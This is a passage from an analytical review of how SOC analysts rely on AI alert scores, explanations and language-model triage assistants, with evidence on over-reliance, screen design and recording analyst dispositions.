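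None of the experiments tests how analysts respond to an informative risk score for each alert. A verdict gives the analyst a conclusion, whereas a score above the threshold only puts the alert in the queue. With a threshold of 0.10, an alert that scores 0.34 is queued even though, if the score is calibrated, it is more likely to be harmless than malicious. Analysts might treat everything in the queue as probably malicious, or take 0.34 as a reason to close the alert quickly. Bono gave his analysts an accuracy figure for each kind of verdict but no score for individual emails. Nguyen and colleagues showed the model's confidence but deliberately made it uninformative.

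Chowdhury and Tanvir also say that few studies examine how such signals affect escalation. A direct test would give two groups of analysts the same alerts, one group with calibrated scores and one without, and record a decision before and after the score appears. The alerts would need to include attacks with low scores as well as harmless activity with high scores. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) is an interview study whose participants worried more about over-reliance than about invented facts. It proposes a similar experiment with senior and junior analysts under time pressure, in which the researchers would vary the reasons, sources and confidence indicators that the model displays.

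## What analysts report and do in working security teams

Experiments can show how often analysts follow a wrong verdict, but they use a fixed set of alerts and often last only an hour or two. Interviews, surveys and field studies with SOC staff show how analysts interpret scores, what they want from an explanation, and which parts of an AI tool's output end up in their reports. Few of these studies check whether analysts' decisions were right, so the studies are better evidence of opinions and habits than of accuracy.

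### How six Navy analysts read two scores

Oesch, Bridges and colleagues (2020), in *An Assessment of the Usability of Machine Learning Based Tools*, watched six analysts from US Navy SOCs use two machine-learning tools on a cyber range, an isolated test network with about 1,000 addresses and simulated users. For each tool, the researchers ran a 75-minute attack in which they infected one machine, stole an administrator's credentials, moved to a second machine and copied files out. The analysts thought aloud as they worked, then answered a survey and joined a focus group.

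One tool was a commercial malware detector that scored files from 1 (harmless) to 10 (malicious). The analysts had little trouble finding malicious files with this score, even if they didn't know how the tool calculated it. The other tool, Situ, scored network traffic by how unusual it was. Unusual traffic is often harmless, so the analysts had to decide which high scores to pursue. The researchers had explained the calculation and taken questions beforehand, but only one of the six analysts said in the focus group that they understood it.

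The analysts used Situ's scores in very different ways. One in effect set a private threshold by looking only at scores above a level they chose, and also ignored events that had moved little data. Another checked which of Situ's models had contributed most to a score, but mainly followed links between addresses. A third knew that several high scores might belong to one attack, but did not know how to choose which to investigate.

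The researchers recorded a false conclusion whenever an analyst mistook harmless activity for an attack. On average, 57% of an analyst's conclusions were false with Situ and 28% with the malware detector. With Situ, the analyst with the private threshold did worst (four of five conclusions were false), and the one who claimed to understand the scores did best (three of seven were false). This fits the researchers' view that analysts need more understanding to use anomaly scores than malware scores, but the comparison covers only two people.

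The analyst with the private threshold also distrusted the malware detector because it reported 100% confidence in every verdict. This distrust was reasonable, since a confidence figure that never changes can't help anyone decide which verdicts to check. Oesch and colleagues instead attribute it to the analyst's unclear idea of how the tool worked.

They also found no correlation between experience and performance, and suggest that some analysts are better suited to some tools. A sample of six is too small to establish either point. At that size, a correlation has to exceed about 0.8 to be statistically significant.

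In the survey, the analysts were almost entirely positive about using the tools at work. The researchers rated the comments from −1 (all negative) to 1 (all positive), and comments about using the tool scored 1 for Situ and 0.83 for the malware detector. The analysts were most positive about Situ, even though more than half of the conclusions they reached with it were false. The paper doesn't mention anyone telling them their error rates before they answered.

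Both tools predate assistants that use a language model to gather evidence and write up a case, but the findings about misread scores still apply to any SOC that displays an anomaly score without telling analysts what to do with it.

### What analysts want from an explanation

*Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, by Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues, reports interviews with 18 security practitioners between November 2021 and September 2022, before language models were common in SOCs. Seven were managers and only two had the job title of security analyst. The researchers described four kinds of explanation: the features behind a verdict, a confidence figure, similar past cases, and the history of the file or address. For each kind, 14 to 16 participants initially thought it would help.

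Ten participants wanted explanations to help them judge whether the model was right, and nine wanted to understand the security event itself. Nobody mentioned the confidence figure as a way to understand the event, presumably because "90% malicious" doesn't describe what the attacker is doing. Participants did not always find rules easier to read than machine-learning models. One manager described staff tracking down the author of a rule to ask what it meant. A rule list that a SOC chooses for its readability can lose that advantage as it grows and its authors leave.

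Rastogi and colleagues studied preferences in more detail, through a survey with 248 responses and interviews with 24 SOC staff. Interviewees wanted evidence and next steps first, such as a known malicious domain and advice on how to respond. They rarely mentioned using charts of feature contributions or uncertainty figures during triage, and one described the graphics as just "OK". Tier 1 analysts preferred short summaries with recommended actions, Tier 2 analysts wanted an account that connected several alerts into one incident, and Tier 3 analysts wanted details of the model and its uncertainty. Interviewees also asked for local context, such as which logs or past incidents a 92% confidence score was based on.

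The claim that analysts would accept lower accuracy for a convincing explanation comes from the paper's abstract, and the findings section contains little direct support for it. The closest is one analyst's remark that extra information with 60% accuracy could still save time, because analysts would learn from experience when to use it. This is hard to learn during triage, because if an analyst believes a bad explanation and closes a real attack as harmless, the alert leaves the queue and the analyst may never hear of the mistake.

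SOCs should also treat this preference as a warning. An analyst can see whether an explanation is relevant and cites evidence, but can't tell from one alert how accurate the tool is. A wrong verdict can also come with a true and relevant fact. For example, a tool may correctly say that a phishing email's sender is a known supplier when an attacker has hijacked that supplier's account. In Bono's phishing trial, analysts missed more attacks when a wrong "harmless" verdict came with a plausible reason. A vendor that improves its explanations but not its verdicts may therefore lead analysts to accept more wrong verdicts. An engineer in the study by Mink and colleagues feared that a wrong explanation would convince an analyst that a real attack was a false positive.

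Rastogi and colleagues summarise their interviews in a "trust–explainability curve", in which trust rises as explanations become more detailed, then peaks and falls. They divided the interviews into short statements, coded each for trust and level of detail, and calculated an average trust score from 1 to 5 for each level. For example, they coded a remark about trusting a system that summarises a threat quickly as high trust at moderate detail. The curve therefore shows how people talked about detail. It doesn't measure how an analyst's trust changes between a short explanation and a long one, or whether the tool deserved that trust.

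The paper also describes a pilot in which analysts triaged ten alerts with either basic explanations or ones adapted to their role. Average triage time was 3.3 minutes with adapted explanations and 4.1 with basic ones. Analysts' trust matched the model's confidence 82% of the time with adapted explanations and 64% with basic ones. The paper doesn't give the number of participants. Matching the model's confidence is also only desirable if that confidence is well calibrated.

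### From false alarms to missed attacks

The practitioners whom Mink and colleagues interviewed said they would drop a tool that raised too many false positives, but not one that missed attacks. They reasoned that every tool misses some attacks and that another tool may catch them. One manager proposed manually investigating any output below 70% certainty. If that policy also covered "harmless" verdicts and the certainty were calibrated, the SOC could close an alert unread when it had a 29% chance of being an attack. By contrast, the cost rule in the running example sends an analyst any alert with more than a 1% chance of being an attack.

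*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, a later interview study, found that as practitioners delegated more work to language models, their concern shifted from false positives to attacks that people would miss by relying too much on the models' output. The researchers interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026, including seven analysts, nine engineers and six managers or security chiefs. All had used language models.

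The tool's place in the workflow may explain much of this shift. If one detector misses an attack, another can still raise an alert. But if a language model wrongly dismisses an alert during triage, the SOC discards a warning about an attack that a detector had already caught. That makes it much harder to argue that another tool will catch the mistake.

The interview method may also have made over-reliance a more prominent concern, because the researchers presented it as one of five predefined risks and asked participants to rate its impact and likelihood. Participants had already discussed problems of their own choosing, but the study can't show how many would have named over-reliance unprompted.

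Most participants preferred help with triage to full automation. They saw more immediate value in using language models to write reports and summarise threat news. Many complained that general-purpose models lacked local knowledge. In one SOC, a model kept flagging the nightly backups as suspicious because large encrypted transfers at night resemble data theft.

Participants disagreed about automatic responses. One analyst thought they were too risky. Another thought delay was worse, because an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. The security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees had already deployed a language-model application that handled part of this work, including triage of impossible-travel alerts. Participants also described competitive pressure that left them little choice about adopting the technology, so a SOC may well automate more than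 its analysts would like.

### An assistant in a university SOC

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed record of actual use, based on a 14-month study inside a large university's SOC. Two doctoral students worked there as Tier 1 analysts and built an assistant using a language model that ran on the SOC's own hardware. The assistant reads a ticket, searches the logs, looks up addresses and files, and drafts a report with a verdict and a recommended action. It can't change anything in the SOC's systems.

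Experienced analysts could choose to use the assistant during the last four months. The researchers examined 108 tickets from six analysts, three of whom had handled 100 of them. Analysts kept the assistant's draft word for word in the closing report on 35 tickets, kept part of it on 63 and discarded it on 10. The researchers' headline figure, that analysts reused the output in more than 90% of cases, includes both full and partial reuse.

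They accepted the assistant's judgement less often than its text, keeping the verdict on 72 tickets (67%) and the recommended action on 74 (69%). On 20 tickets they filed essentially the whole draft and changed only the recommendation. The counts in the paper imply the following verdicts:

| Assistant's draft verdict | Tickets | Closed as benign | Closed as uncertain | Closed as malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
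| Benign | 38 | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain | 40 | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious | 30 | 7 | 1 | 22 |

Analysts hardly used the assistant until they could easily check its work. For the first four weeks, it reported the results of its lookups as text, and one analyst insisted on repeating each lookup by hand. Only three of the 108 tickets studied came from this period. The researchers then made the software attach a screenshot of each page it consulted. Analysts already put such screenshots in their own reports, and they knew that the language model could not have invented the images because it produced only text. The other 105 tickets came over about the next nine weeks. The assistant's share of all SOC tickets rose from 1.4% in the first four weeks to 47.9% in the last four.

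The timing and the analysts' comments suggest that the screenshots made a real difference, but its size is uncertain. Three earlier tickets are too few for a comparison, and no control group continued without screenshots. The analysts also gained practice, wrote their own instructions for the assistant and received a new report layout, so the screenshots were not the only change.

A screenshot shows that a lookup returned a certain result, but the result may have nothing to do with the alert. In one case, a computer had contacted a harmless website that reports a visitor's public address. The alert cited a known piece of malware as an example of software that uses such sites. The assistant looked up the malware and wrote its report as though the computer were infected, but the analyst closed the ticket as benign. A genuine screenshot of the malware lookup would still have been misleading.

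### Does reuse show justified trust?

The reuse rate doesn't distinguish drafts that analysts checked and found correct from drafts they may have only skimmed. On 91 of the 108 tickets, the analyst sent the assistant no messages after the opening request. Some of these analysts may have studied the evidence carefully before filing the report, but reading leaves little trace in the logs.

Banstola and colleagues think their observations ease the concern about over-trust. Analysts changed verdicts and removed recommendations, and one asked where a web address came from and discovered that the assistant had invented it. This is reasonable evidence that analysts didn't paste in every draft blindly. The researchers compared drafts with the raw lookup results and recorded no other invention of this kind. But they acknowledge that nobody independently reinvestigated the tickets, so the study can't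 show how often the assistant or the analysts reached the right verdict.

Of the 36 verdicts that analysts changed, 34 became less serious, and no analyst changed a benign verdict. The analysts may have been right every time, because they had local knowledge that the assistant lacked. Fifteen of the uncertain tickets that they closed as benign came from one rule about a tunnelling service, which lets outsiders reach a computer inside the network. The analysts knew that students often set up these tunnels for their own projects. But an attacker's tunnel would trigger the same rule, and an analyst who has seen many harmless ones could easily close that ticket as benign too.

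An independent check of the 38 benign verdicts would help, but the sample is too small to show that errors are rare enough. Even if all 38 proved correct, the true error rate could still be as high as about 8% (with 95% confidence). By the estimate drawn from Bono's trial, a SOC where a miss does as much harm as 100 false alarms needs fewer than about 1 in 140 benign verdicts (0.7%) to be wrong. Confirming that would take about 420 randomly chosen verdicts with no errors.

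The 108 tickets weren't a random sample either, because analysts chose which ones to give the assistant and may have avoided those they expected it to handle badly. The researchers gave access only to analysts whom managers considered more experienced, to reduce the chance that mistakes would go unnoticed. The assistant also had no official approval, so analysts used it at their own risk, and the researchers expect that this made the analysts more cautious. Analysts could rely on the assistant more if a SOC officially adopted it and gave it to new staff.

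The study links trust to analysts' freedom to adapt the assistant, but report layout is a simpler explanation for the evidence. The median similarity between draft and closing report was 98.2% when analysts had written their own instructions and 69.8% with the original ones. The analysts' instructions also set the report's layout, so drafts already in their preferred format needed less editing whether or not they trusted the assistant more. Even reports that analysts wrote from scratch scored about 50% on similarity, because they mentioned the same addresses and computers as the draft.

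### What analysts say and what the logs show

The university study allows a direct comparison of users' claims about how long a ticket takes with the recorded times. The three main users estimated their usual times before they had access to the assistant, and later said how much time it saved them.

| Analyst | Estimated time by hand | Median time with the assistant | Claimed saving |
|---|---|---|---|
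| A2 | 10 to 20 minutes | 9.9 minutes | About half |
| A3 | About 15 minutes, up to an hour if unfamiliar | 7.6 minutes | About 40% |
| A5 | 8 minutes if routine, 20 to 30 if complex | 20.6 minutes | 10 minutes a ticket |

The records fit the claims of A2 and A3 fairly well. A5's claim of saving ten minutes can't hold for routine tickets, which take only eight. The logged times include interruptions, so A5 may have worked faster than the median suggests. Banstola and colleagues put the overall saving at 30% to 50%, but this figure depends on the analysts' own estimates because nobody measured how long tickets took by hand.

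Claims about how carefully analysts check are harder to verify. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* warns that its participants may have overstated how thoroughly they check a language model's output. One manager told Mink and colleagues that he knew of nobody who reacts to an alert without investigating first, but investigating before reacting offers little protection when the tool recommends doing nothing. At the university, analysts changed 28 of 40 uncertain verdicts and 8 of 30 malicious ones, but none of the 38 benign ones. Leaving the benign verdicts alone was right if they were all correct, but the pattern also fits Bono's results for wrong "harmless" verdicts.

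Analysts also say they want help with the work but want to make the decisions themselves, and the logs partly support this. University analysts kept the assistant's text far more often than its judgement. A separate study by Singh and colleagues, which Banstola and colleagues summarise, examined 3,090 questions that 45 SOC analysts asked language models over ten months, and found that they mostly wanted help understanding technical data and improving their writing. The records of these questions do not show how far the answers influenced the analysts' decisions.

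Towards the end of the university study, A2 said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion", using the researchers' name for the assistant. A2 still made the final decision on every ticket. But if the remark was literally true, the later records contain no unaided decisions by A2 to compare with the assisted ones.

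## Showing scores and explanations to analysts

Designers of an alert screen decide whether analysts are asked for their own judgement before seeing the tool's verdict, whether they see a number or a coloured label, what they learn about the tool's past errors, and how much work it takes to disagree with it. Researchers have tested some of these choices, but mostly outside security and rarely with working analysts.

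### A number or a band

Analysts can use a calibrated score to judge how likely an attack is and how far the alert is above the threshold. A SOC should calibrate its scores before displaying them, because uncalibrated scores can only rank alerts.

A band such as "low" or "high" is quicker to read than a numeric score, but it can mislead. In the running example, a SOC with a threshold of 0.05 might label scores from 0.05 to 0.2 "low". That band holds 120 alerts a day, 12 of them attacks. An analyst who closed them all because they were labelled "low" would save $2,400 in investigations and lose $24,000 in missed attacks. Every alert in the queue is worth investigating, so "investigate" and "investigate first" would be better labels than "low" and "high". The screen could also give the frequency in words, such as "about 10 in 100 alerts like this are attacks".

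*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* advises against "high risk" and "low risk" labels because they lead people to accept or reject an alert too early. That sounds right to me for people in a hurry, but the study behind the advice used continuous scales and never showed anyone such labels.

### Putting the score beside the threshold

Chowdhury and Tanvir propose a tool that calibrates each alert's score, compares it with the threshold from the cost rule, and recommends escalating any alert that scores at or above the threshold. The tool also labels each alert's uncertainty as high, medium or low. A safety rule escalates highly uncertain alerts even when they score below the threshold.

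They compared three displays on UNSW-NB15, the public dataset behind their threshold results, at the same ten-to-one cost ratio. The analysts were simulated: each display stood for a fixed rule about which scores to escalate. The random forest gave these results:

| Simulated display | Escalation rule | Attacks missed | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | Raw score of 0.5 or more | 27,400 | 12,034 | 286,034 |
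| Raw score | Raw score of 0.7 or more | 27,509 | 7,681 | 282,771 |
| Decision-aligned | Calibrated score of 0.0909 or more | 77 | 18,007 | 18,777 |

False alarms rose by 50% with the random forest and by 57% with logistic regression. The increase is worthwhile according to the cost figures, but a team already working at capacity would have to find time for the extra alerts.

The experiment in effect compares thresholds. No one saw the displays, so it can't show whether analysts who read "0.12, escalate" would escalate. It also doesn't support the claim that a raw score is worse than a bare label, since the raw-score rule cost slightly less with the random forest. Chowdhury and Tanvir have planned a study with 25 students and 15 practitioners.

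The uncertainty label did not contribute to the savings either, although the paper partly credits it. The label marks scores between 0.45 and 0.55 as highly uncertain, but these are all far above the threshold of 0.0909, so the safety rule never applies. An alert that scores 0.5 may or may not be an attack, but it is clearly worth investigating. With a threshold of 0.05, the label belongs on scores of around 0.04 to 0.06, where the decision to investigate is close.

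A separate flag can warn analysts that the model has little data on a kind of device or event, so they know where their own checks matter most. But analysts may read a missing flag as reassurance. In tests by Kisielewicz and colleagues, ModernBERT gave many unfamiliar attacks confident "harmless" scores, and a flag based only on the score would have stayed off for all of those attacks.

The screen can also help analysts decide, after the first look, whether to close an alert or pass it to Tier 2. Suppose that passing it on costs $120 for an hour's work and a missed attack costs $2,000. By the cost rule, the analyst should close the alert only if the remaining chance of an attack is below 6%. An analyst who is 80% sure that an alert is harmless may feel ready to close it, even though that leaves a 20% chance of an attack. Showing the 6% limit on the screen would correct that.

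### The tool's track record

An overall accuracy figure is little help in judging a single alert. The tool's record for the same alert type and verdict is more useful: "Of 400 'harmless' verdicts on sign-in alerts that we checked this quarter, 8 were wrong." The number of checks matters as much as the error rate, because a clean record over 20 checks is weak evidence. The checks also have to be independent of the verdict, or the record will partly measure how often analysts agreed with the tool.

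Bono showed his analysts an accurate track record for each kind of verdict the agent gave, but they still missed 46% of the attacks it had wrongly called harmless. Every analyst who saw verdicts also saw the track record, so the trial can't show whether they would have done worse without it.

The wording of an AI's error rate may matter. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes three experiments with an invented medical diagnosis task and a biased AI. One tested whether the framing of the AI's error rate changes how people interpret it. The paper concludes that warnings reduce how far people take on the AI's bias. A SOC might therefore write "1 in 50 was wrong" rather than "98% accurate". However, an overall error rate averages over easy and hard cases, and an attacker will try to produce the hard ones.

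### Comparing explanation styles

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* compared four ways of explaining an AI recommendation. Twelve security analysts and twelve graduate students each judged four simulated alerts with each style. One style was a confidence bar, and another was a rationale of two or three sentences. The counterfactual style stated what would have changed the recommendation and sometimes let people alter the inputs with sliders. The hybrid style showed the confidence bar first and the rationale on request.

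The paper's results table has no column headings, but its text implies this order:

| | Confidence bar | Written rationale | Counterfactual | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65% | 71% | 78% | 82% |
| Time per alert | 18.4 s | 16.7 s | 21.2 s | 19.1 s |
| Workload (0–100) | 37.5 | 42.1 | 58.3 | 49.6 |
| Trust score (0–100) | 54.2 | 62.7 | 71.4 | 77.9 |

The hybrid explanation took less effort than the counterfactual one, and accuracy did not differ significantly between them. This gives some support to showing a short answer first and more detail on request. But every condition included an explanation, and the paper doesn't report accuracy separately for right and wrong recommendations. The hybrid may have helped people spot errors, or it may have persuaded them to follow a tool that was usually right. The paper's "trust calibration" score comes from a questionnaire about trust,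 so a higher score means people trusted the tool more, not that their trust was better judged. The author works for Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products.

The paper suggests written rationales as the main explanation style for junior analysts, despite reporting that novices over-trusted them. A SOC would be safer giving its newest staff the underlying facts first.

### Evidence for and against

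A screen can list the evidence on both sides and leave the verdict to the analyst, which makes it harder to overlook a fact that doesn't fit. But the list takes longer to read than a verdict, and showing three points on each side can make a one-sided case look balanced.

*ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) tested an assistant that works roughly this way. It learned from simulated analysts which groups of network features were useful for which alerts, and it suggests a selection of them for each new alert. SHAP charts then show how each feature counts for or against every type of attack, with no recommended answer.

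Thirteen people tried it, only one of whom had used an intrusion detection system before. They classified four alerts in each condition:

| | All features | ContextBuddy's selection | Selection, with all features on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65.4% | 86.5% | 65.4% |
| Average time per alert | 187 s | 142 s | 183 s |
| Trust in the explanations | 5.23 | 4.95 | 4.94 |

The gain of 21 percentage points is 11 more correct answers out of 52. Seven of those 11 were on one type of case, a harmless event that the classifier had misclassified as an attack. Each participant saw one such case per condition. Participants seem to have had explanations in all three conditions, so the result supports showing fewer features, but it doesn't show whether withholding a verdict helped.

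The last column shows a risk of offering detail on request. When people could switch to the full set of features, the whole gain in accuracy disappeared. They said that the two views sometimes conflicted on difficult alerts, and they didn't know which to follow. That condition always came last, so tiredness may explain part of the drop. Experienced analysts might also use the extra detail better. Still, the first screen should show the strongest evidence against the tool's suggestion, so that analysts can see it without clicking.

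### When explanations persuade too well

The strongest recent evidence on this comes from medicine. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions alone, then saw a language model's answer with its sources. They rated whether each source supported the answer and could then revise their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

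| | No source judged supportive | At least one judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected an error after right advice | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
| Kept a correct answer despite wrong advice | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

Following a well-supported answer was sensible on average, because the model was right on 92.9% of questions where most raters found support and 65.8% of the others. But when a source seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians gave up a correct one in 15 of 23 cases. The researchers did not assign support at random, so physicians who already found an answer convincing may have read its sources more generously. The percentages are also rough because there were so few cases. The pattern still resembles what happened in the university SOC, where a genuine screenshot could accompany a misleading report.

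In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) assigned displays at random to 240 participants, who judged used-car prices with advice that combined an assessment of the photographs and one of the specifications. The advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed. Showing people both assessments made them follow the advice more when the assessments agreed, even when the advice was wrong, and made no difference when the assessments disagreed. Explanations improved accuracy by making people follow the advice more, not by helping them tell good advice from bad.

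Many alert screens list several detectors that flagged the same event. If the new-country and impossible-travel signals both rely on the same incorrect location, their agreement adds no evidence, and the screen should show that they share a source. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate assessments only when they conflict, and explaining what the conflict means for reliability.

*AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, found that people made more errors with wrong AI suggestions than with no suggestion, whether they saw a label alone, written reasoning or highlighted text. Afroogh and colleagues cite a study of 457 clinicians in which a biased AI with explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations didn't help the clinicians notice the bias.

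*AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five experiments with 731 people, in which explanations reduced over-reliance on AI only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task unaided. For a SOC, this favours linking to the exact log line over describing it in a paragraph.

### Deciding before the verdict appears

"Cognitive forcing" designs make people think before accepting advice, for example by hiding it until they have committed to an answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an experiment with 199 people in which three such designs reduced over-reliance compared with two ordinary explanation displays. People who enjoy mental effort benefited more.

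Cognitive forcing has drawbacks. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) notes that it also made people follow correct advice less often. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of psychiatric violence, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations. People also tend to find the most effective designs frustrating and cumbersome, according to earlier research reviewed in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026).

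These sources describe the burden of recording a first judgement as effort and annoyance but do not measure it in minutes, which a SOC can estimate for itself. If recording a first judgement adds 30 seconds to each of 300 daily alerts, the team loses 150 minutes a day, enough for 15 investigations. If the team made up the time by skipping the 15 lowest-scoring alerts in the queue, it would miss at most one or two attacks. Recording first judgements is therefore worth the time if it raises the share of attacks that analysts recognise by about two percentage points. Asking for them on a random tenth of alerts would take only 15 minutes a day and still supply the unaided decisions needed to measure reliance.

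### A reason for agreeing as well as for overruling

If a tool requires a written reason only when analysts overrule it, they can clear the queue faster by agreeing. Requiring a reason in both cases removes that incentive and leaves a record of what the analyst checked. The risk is that an analyst with 30 alerts left will paste in boilerplate such as "agree with AI".

Having analysts pick from a short list works better than asking them for a long written explanation. They select the evidence that decided the verdict, such as "address belongs to our VPN", and mark whether they confirmed it outside the tool. Asking what would make the verdict wrong probably gets more thought, but it also annoys people, so it is best kept for "harmless" verdicts on important systems.

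### One alert, two screens

On a typical screen, the sign-in alert with a new country, a new device and impossible travel has a red banner that reads "HIGH RISK: 82". Below it are the verdict, "Likely account compromise", and a fluent paragraph that mentions all three signals. A bar chart repeats them. The "Confirm" button closes the window, while "Override" opens a text box that the analyst must fill in.

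The redesigned screen opens with the facts alone: the account, the device, both locations and the times. The analyst chooses "probably an attack", "probably harmless" or "can't tell yet". The rest then appears:

- **Score:** 0.475, so about 48 in 100 such sign-ins are attacks. The threshold for investigation is 0.05.
- **For an attack:** new country (1.5 points), new device (1.0), impossible travel (2.0). The first and third both depend on the same location lookup.
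- **Against:** the sign-in passed the second authentication step, and the account has downloaded nothing since.
- **Not known:** the laptop's sensor is offline.
- **Track record:** of 240 similar alerts investigated in the past 90 days, 110 were attacks.

The analyst recognises the company's VPN, removes both location signals and sees the score fall to 0.03. Clicking either "Close" or "Escalate" brings up a prompt for the fact that decided the case. The analyst can open further logs with one click. The amount of evidence for each part of this screen varies, and there is none for the screen as a whole, so a SOC should try it on some of its alerts before replacing its old screen.

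### Signs that a design is failing

An overrule rate near zero is a good sign only if the tool is nearly always right. Suppose independent checks find that 5% of "harmless" verdicts are wrong, but analysts overrule only 0.5% of "harmless" verdicts. Analysts are catching at most a tenth of those errors. The SOC should calculate the overrule rate separately for each kind of verdict, since frequent overruling of "malicious" verdicts can hide that nobody questions the "harmless" ones. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a clinical review, recommends recording the first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, then examining changes from right to wrong as well as useful corrections.

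Analysts may also ignore the score altogether. This is hard to see from their decisions, because a careful analyst who never looks at the score will still escalate more of the high-scoring alerts, since more of them are attacks. Hiding the score on a random sample of alerts is a clearer test. If analysts are just as accurate and fast without the score, it isn't helping them judge alerts, though it may still be useful for ordering the queue.

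Analysts may be deciding faster because they are getting better or because they have stopped checking. The SOC can find out which by planting test alerts, made as Bono did by pairing a confirmed attack with a "harmless" verdict and a plausible reason. If the median decision time falls from eight minutes to three and analysts still catch the planted errors, they have become more efficient. If they catch fewer, they are saving time by checking less carefully.

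Some planted attacks should appear without a verdict, because analysts miss some attacks even when nothing misleads them. With two planted alerts per analyst each week, a ten-person team would have seen 40 alerts with a verdict and 40 without after four weeks. That is enough to detect a gap as large as the one in Bono's trial, but eight alerts per person are too few to judge an individual. The tests would take about 200 minutes of the team's time a week.

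Bono ran his test in an experiment, but testing analysts in a live queue needs more care. A duty manager should know which alerts are planted and stop any response before it reaches a real user or machine. The SOC must also keep the results out of its attack statistics and training data. Analysts should know that tests occur and see the answer soon after each one, since the feedback makes the test useful practice. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends training clinicians with deliberately wrong AI advice for the same reason. If the tests are too frequent or too easy to recognise, analysts will learn to spot the tests instead of the attacks.

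## Collecting analyst feedback that can be used as data

Most of what a SOC learns about its scoring tool comes from the dispositions that analysts record on ordinary alerts. Analysts record them to clear a queue, so the dispositions have gaps and biases that matter when someone uses them to judge a score or train a model. Ndichu and colleagues distinguish an alert's true label from the label an analyst assigns, which is the only one in a SOC's records, and allow for alerts that nobody decided on.

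### Why "false positive" is too coarse

In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) interviewed 21 practitioners from seven SOCs. The title comes from a lead analyst's estimate of the share of the SOC's alarms that were false positives. The interviews suggested that most such alarms are benign triggers, such as correct alerts about outdated software that an organisation keeps on purpose. By contrast, one team received a mistaken alarm for SQL injection whenever a customer sold a piece of furniture called a "drop table". SQL injection is an attack that slips database commands into a web request, and "drop table" is also a command that deletes data.

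Only the furniture alarm was a mistake by the detector. To keep such cases apart, a closing form needs at least these options:

| Disposition | Meaning | Example | Use as evidence about the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Hostile activity, successful or not | Password guessing that a firewall blocked | Supports a high score |
| Wrong detection | Ordinary activity that the tool took for an attack | The furniture order | Counts against a high score |
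| Authorised activity | A real security event that the organisation had approved or accepted | A scheduled vulnerability scan | None; add an exception |
| Duplicate | A repeat of an alert that someone has already judged | The fortieth alert from one scan | None; link it to the first alert |
| Undecided | The evidence does not settle the question | The laptop's owner never replied | None yet; review it later |

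Only wrong detections are evidence against the score. A single one is weak evidence, because nine in ten alerts that score 0.10 should turn out harmless.

Authorised activity is different because the tool may have identified the behaviour correctly and missed only that it was permitted. In a penetration test, hired testers attack the organisation's own systems with real techniques, so their alerts should score high. If the SOC records these alerts as false positives and trains the model on them, the model learns to treat those techniques as harmless. It is better to add an exception for the testers' addresses and the dates of the test. The exception should also keep these alerts out of the queue and the reliability table. If alerts from approved scans keep reaching them, fewer of the alerts at that score will be attacks than the score implies.

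These categories cover a large share of alerts. Yang and colleagues classified the network alerts of a research computing centre from 2020 to 2022 with help from two of its analysts. About 49% (7.1 million) were benign triggers, of which 2.7 million came from penetration tests by outside firms. Another 27% were failed attack attempts. The remaining 24% were still unexplained after a good deal of manual work.

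A SOC has to define "malicious" before it counts anything. At this centre, the base rate is about 0.01% if only successful attacks count, but more than a quarter if failed attacks are included. The loss L in the cost rule has to follow the same definition, because ignoring an attack that has already failed often causes no loss.

Analysts also need "undecided" as an option because they often can't find out whether someone approved an activity. Yang and colleagues found 384 internal addresses that were scanning other machines for no documented reason. Some were scanners that SOC members had set up themselves. One of Alahmadi's interviewees described a surge of strange traffic that came from a new security tool nobody had told the SOC about. Without an "undecided" option, an analyst in a hurry will probably choose "false positive".

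Duplicate alerts make the evidence look stronger than it is. Ghifiardi and Rachman (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, studied 74,909 alerts from a telecommunications company. The alerts formed only 503 distinct patterns on the seven features they used, an average of about 149 alerts per pattern. If an analyst looks at one alert and closes 400 like it in bulk, the SOC has collected only one judgement.

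### What to record at closure

Besides the disposition, each record should hold:

- the fact that decided the case, with a link to the log line or asset record that supports it
- the score, the threshold and the model version at the time
- which of the tool's outputs the analyst saw before deciding
- who decided, when, and how long the alert was open
- how the alert reached the analyst (above the threshold, audit sample, user report or test)
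- any later correction, stored beside the original label instead of replacing it.

Briguet, in *Human-Augmented SOCs*, argues that a false-positive flag alone does little to improve future detection, but that an explanation of why the behaviour was harmless can. Briguet manages products for a security vendor and offers no data, but the point is reasonable, because a flag contains no information about causes such as a company VPN.

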